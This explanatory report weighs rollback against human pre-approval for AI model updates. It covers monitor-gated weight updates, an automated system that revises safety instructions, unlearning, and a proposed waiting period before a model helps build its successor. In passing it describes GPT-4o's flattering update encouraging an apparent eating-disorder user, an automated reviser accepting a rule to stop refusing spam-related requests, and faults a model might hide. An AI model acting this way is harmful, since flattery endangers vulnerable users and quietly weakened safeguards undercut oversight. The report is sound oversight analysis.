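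Aether names readable memory and the ability to roll back an update as the two properties that most affect the risk from agents that keep learning. *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026) notes that undoing a harmful weight update may require an old checkpoint or a new training run. Aether also suggests that a system that learns in its weights could hold back each update until a monitor has approved the output it comes from, and does not expect this to make the system much less capable. Approval would then be automatic for each update and would depend entirely on the monitor.

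Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, built a working example for text. Their system wraps a frozen model in written rules and safety instructions, which another model revises one change at a time. Each proposed change must first meet fixed limits, such as a ban on phrases like "always comply". Software then tests it and restores the previous version exactly if harmful answers increase or the model refuses too many harmless requests. A log records every decision. The software once rejected a good change because one test result was missing. Khan and colleagues corrected the comparison and decided again, and the log shows both decisions.

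These checks stopped nine of 11 distinct proposals in the first series, including two that would have increased measured harm. With the two accepted changes, harmful requests to a second model succeeded 10.7% of the time, compared with 5.3% under the original instructions, though the test had so few items that chance could explain the difference. In a later series, the software accepted an instruction not to refuse automation requests over concerns such as spam. The instruction had not increased measured harm, but Khan and colleagues write that they would not release it without human review. A person can see at once what is wrong with such an instruction, so human review has some use even in a system with perfect rollback.

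### What stays after the model is gone

Restoring an old checkpoint changes only what the model does next. If the faulty model has told a customer someone else's address, the customer still knows it. An agent may also have sent emails, paid invoices or deleted files. Operators can reverse some of these actions one by one, but only if they have a log of them.

Users may also have acted on what the model told them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked the flattering version of GPT-4o to celebrate hunger pangs, and it did. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and a rollback cannot undo the effect on someone who has already believed similar encouragement. An operator can at least tell affected users that the model was faulty, if it knows who used the model and when.

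The faulty model's answers may also remain in training sets, other agents' memories and public web pages after the rollback. Training the restored checkpoint on those answers could bring back the fault through subliminal learning. If the faulty model screened data or graded other models, those decisions are suspect too.

Rollback works only on copies that the operator controls. Once a company publishes a model's weights for download, it can replace the file on its own site, but it can't withdraw the copies that others have made. Of the two policies, only approval before release can prevent harm from a fault in a published model.

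### Removing one update from the middle of a series

Operators often discover a fault after several later updates have built on it. Suppose a company running Model 24 learns that the update that produced Model 21, which was meant to shorten answers, also trained the model to leave out statements of uncertainty. If the company recorded which updates led to which and who wrote the data, it can work out what to do with each update.

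| Model | Built on | Subject of the update | Who wrote the data | After a return to Model 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 20 | Shorter answers | Model 20 | Leave it out |
| 22 | 21 | Product catalog | Model 21 | Write new data and train again |
| 23 | 22 | Refund policy | Employees | Reuse the data and train again |
| 24 | 23 | Troubleshooting guide | Model 22 | Write new data and train again |

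This is the most reliable method because the resulting model is built without the flawed update. It is also the slowest, because the company needs two new datasets and three new training runs, and then has to test the result. In the meantime, it could run Model 20 with the refund policy and catalog in its prompt.

A quicker but imperfect option is to subtract the flawed update. If the company has saved Models 20 and 21, it can calculate how much each weight changed between them and subtract that change from Model 24. But later training started from weights the flawed update had already changed, so subtracting the update may not undo its effects on that training.

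A single weight is enough to show the problem. Say it starts at 0, and each update moves it halfway to the value that suits the new data. The flawed update aims for 10 and moves the weight to 5. The next update aims for 4, so it moves the weight from 5 to 4.5, a change of −0.5. Subtracting the first change gives

4.5 − 5 = −0.5

Without the flawed update, the second update would have moved the weight from 0 to 2. Subtracting the flawed update therefore produces a value that the weight would not have reached either with that update or without it. Real models have billions of interacting weights, so the result may be close to what the company wants or far from it, and the company can find out only by testing.

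Updates are easier to remove if developers plan ahead and store them as detachable parts. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) presents a method that gives each factual correction its own key. Deleting a key restored the model's original answer to that question, and the other corrections still worked. The demonstration used separate facts, which rarely depend on each other, but adapters can. For example, a troubleshooting adapter that was trained with a shorter-answers adapter attached may work badly once the shorter-answers adapter is removed. *Beyond Learning* (2026) explores transplanting parts of a model to restore abilities that an update damaged, while keeping the rest of the update. This relies on each ability depending on only some of the model's inner layers, which may not be true of a broad habit such as flattery.

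Unlearning means making a trained model lose something it learned. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the unwanted data, as in the table. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops showing the knowledge or behavior. They take much less computation, but they may only suppress it, so that an unusual prompt or later training brings it back. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence of removal, just as it was weak evidence of safety for the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained partly on insecure code. Until engineers can confirm that the knowledge or behavior is gone, a board should treat approximate unlearning as another update that needs approval.

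### When approval is worth its cost

Pre-approval is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds what it costs:

p × c × (D + U) > C

Here p is the chance that an update is bad even though it has passed the automatic tests, and c is the share of those bad updates that review stops. D is the harm a bad update does before it is rolled back, and U is the harm that rollback can't undo. C is the loss from review and delay, including the good updates that reviewers block by mistake. An objection counts toward c only if it stops the release, so the doubts of OpenAI's testers would count as a miss.

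The table applies the rule to an adapter that drafts one person's emails and to a shared model with ten million users. All the figures are invented.

| | Adapter for one user | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the update is bad (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Share of bad updates that review stops (c) | 20% | 20% |
| Harm while live (D) | $20 | $5 million |
| Harm that remains (U) | $5 | $3 million |
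| Average harm prevented, p × c × (D + U) | $0.10 | $32,000 |
| Cost of review and delay (C) | $10 | $24,000 |

For the adapter, ten minutes of a reader's time costs a hundred times more than the harm it prevents. Rollback is clearly better, provided the user can easily detach the adapter. Review would be worth its cost only if a bad update did more than $2,500 of damage, which is possible if the adapter can also make payments.

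If a million customers have such adapters, however, they probably all come from the same prompt, filters and training settings. There is a 2% chance of a fault in that shared procedure, which would put $25 million at risk. Reviewing the procedure once might cost $20,000 and would prevent $100,000 of harm on average. The sensible policy is to approve the procedure before release and rely on rollback for each adapter.

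Reviewing the shared model saves slightly more than it costs. This estimate assumes that a bad update does ten cents of harm per user per day and stays live for five days, about as long as the GPT-4o update lasted. Review costs 40 hours of reading at $100 an hour and two days of delay at $10,000 a day. With these numbers, review has to stop at least 15% of bad updates to break even. A board that has never measured its catch rate can't tell whether it stops that many.

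A staged release can change whether human review before release is worth its cost. Suppose a trial on 1% of users would reveal 80% of bad updates. The average harm from a bad update then falls from $8 million to about $1.7 million, and the benefit of human review falls to about $6,700, well below its cost. But if the faults are ones users enjoy, the trial may reveal almost none of them, and the benefit of review goes back to $32,000. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on what a trial is likely to miss, such as flattery, leaked personal details and rare dangerous answers.

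Delay can also be harmful. If an update repairs a security hole, each day of review leaves users at risk, so it may be safer to release it quickly with automatic rollback turned on. An emergency rollback shouldn't have to wait for a full review either, since people have already approved the old checkpoint. Someone should still check whether the old checkpoint has a fault that the withdrawn update fixed.

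The rule works badly when U is enormous and nobody can estimate p. If a fault could lead to many deaths, guesses of one in 10,000 and one in ten million give very different answers, and the board can't tell from past updates which guess is right. It would do better to put such updates in the full-review or forbidden class than to rely on the calculation.

### A wait before one model helps build the next

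Harm that rollback can't undo is especially hard to limit when a model helps build its successor. Withdrawing the first model doesn't change the second, which may have inherited the first's faults through training data, code or research decisions.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for a legal speed limit on AI systems that improve AI systems (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not help make future frontier models more capable until a waiting period had passed. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it considerably. Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable.

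Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in such research (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei has said the delay could grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

Unlike pre-approval, a waiting period ends on schedule whether or not anyone has examined the model. People can use the model for other work in the meantime, which gives faults time to appear before they carry over to a successor. Fourteen days would have been ample time to notice GPT-4o's flattery, but may be too short for a fault that shows only in long projects or one that the model hides. The wait is therefore most useful alongside the risk assessments and outside testing that Amodei also wants the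 law to require.

Some critics consider the delay too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the idea but wants a longer period. Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. For Anthropic's 14 days, the group estimates about two weeks. Both figures come from a model with wide uncertainty. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and gets less than three months of extra time before a possible catastrophe. These calculations measure how much later dangerous systems would arrive. For a reviewer, the number of faults people would find during the wait matters more, but nobody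 has estimated it.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects that the plan is "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and their smaller competitors can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argues that big laboratories with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September, he had already argued for product liability instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

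The objection is a weak argument against the wait itself, which, as Amodei words it, would apply only to much stronger frontier models, but it is a good argument against requiring full human review of every update to every model. In the example above, a $10 review of one adapter prevented ten cents of harm, and a small company with hundreds of custom models would have to pay for hundreds of such reviews.

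Liability is closer to rollback because it takes effect after the harm. It gives a company a reason to invest in review without prescribing how. It works well when a court can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, but much worse when the harm is widely spread, hard to trace or too large for any company to compensate. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and shares this position in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

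Small models are not always low-risk, either. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and customize, which may leave the models with few safeguards. A developer can't roll back such a model after publishing it, so the case for checking it first depends more on the harm people could do with it than on the size of the company that made it.
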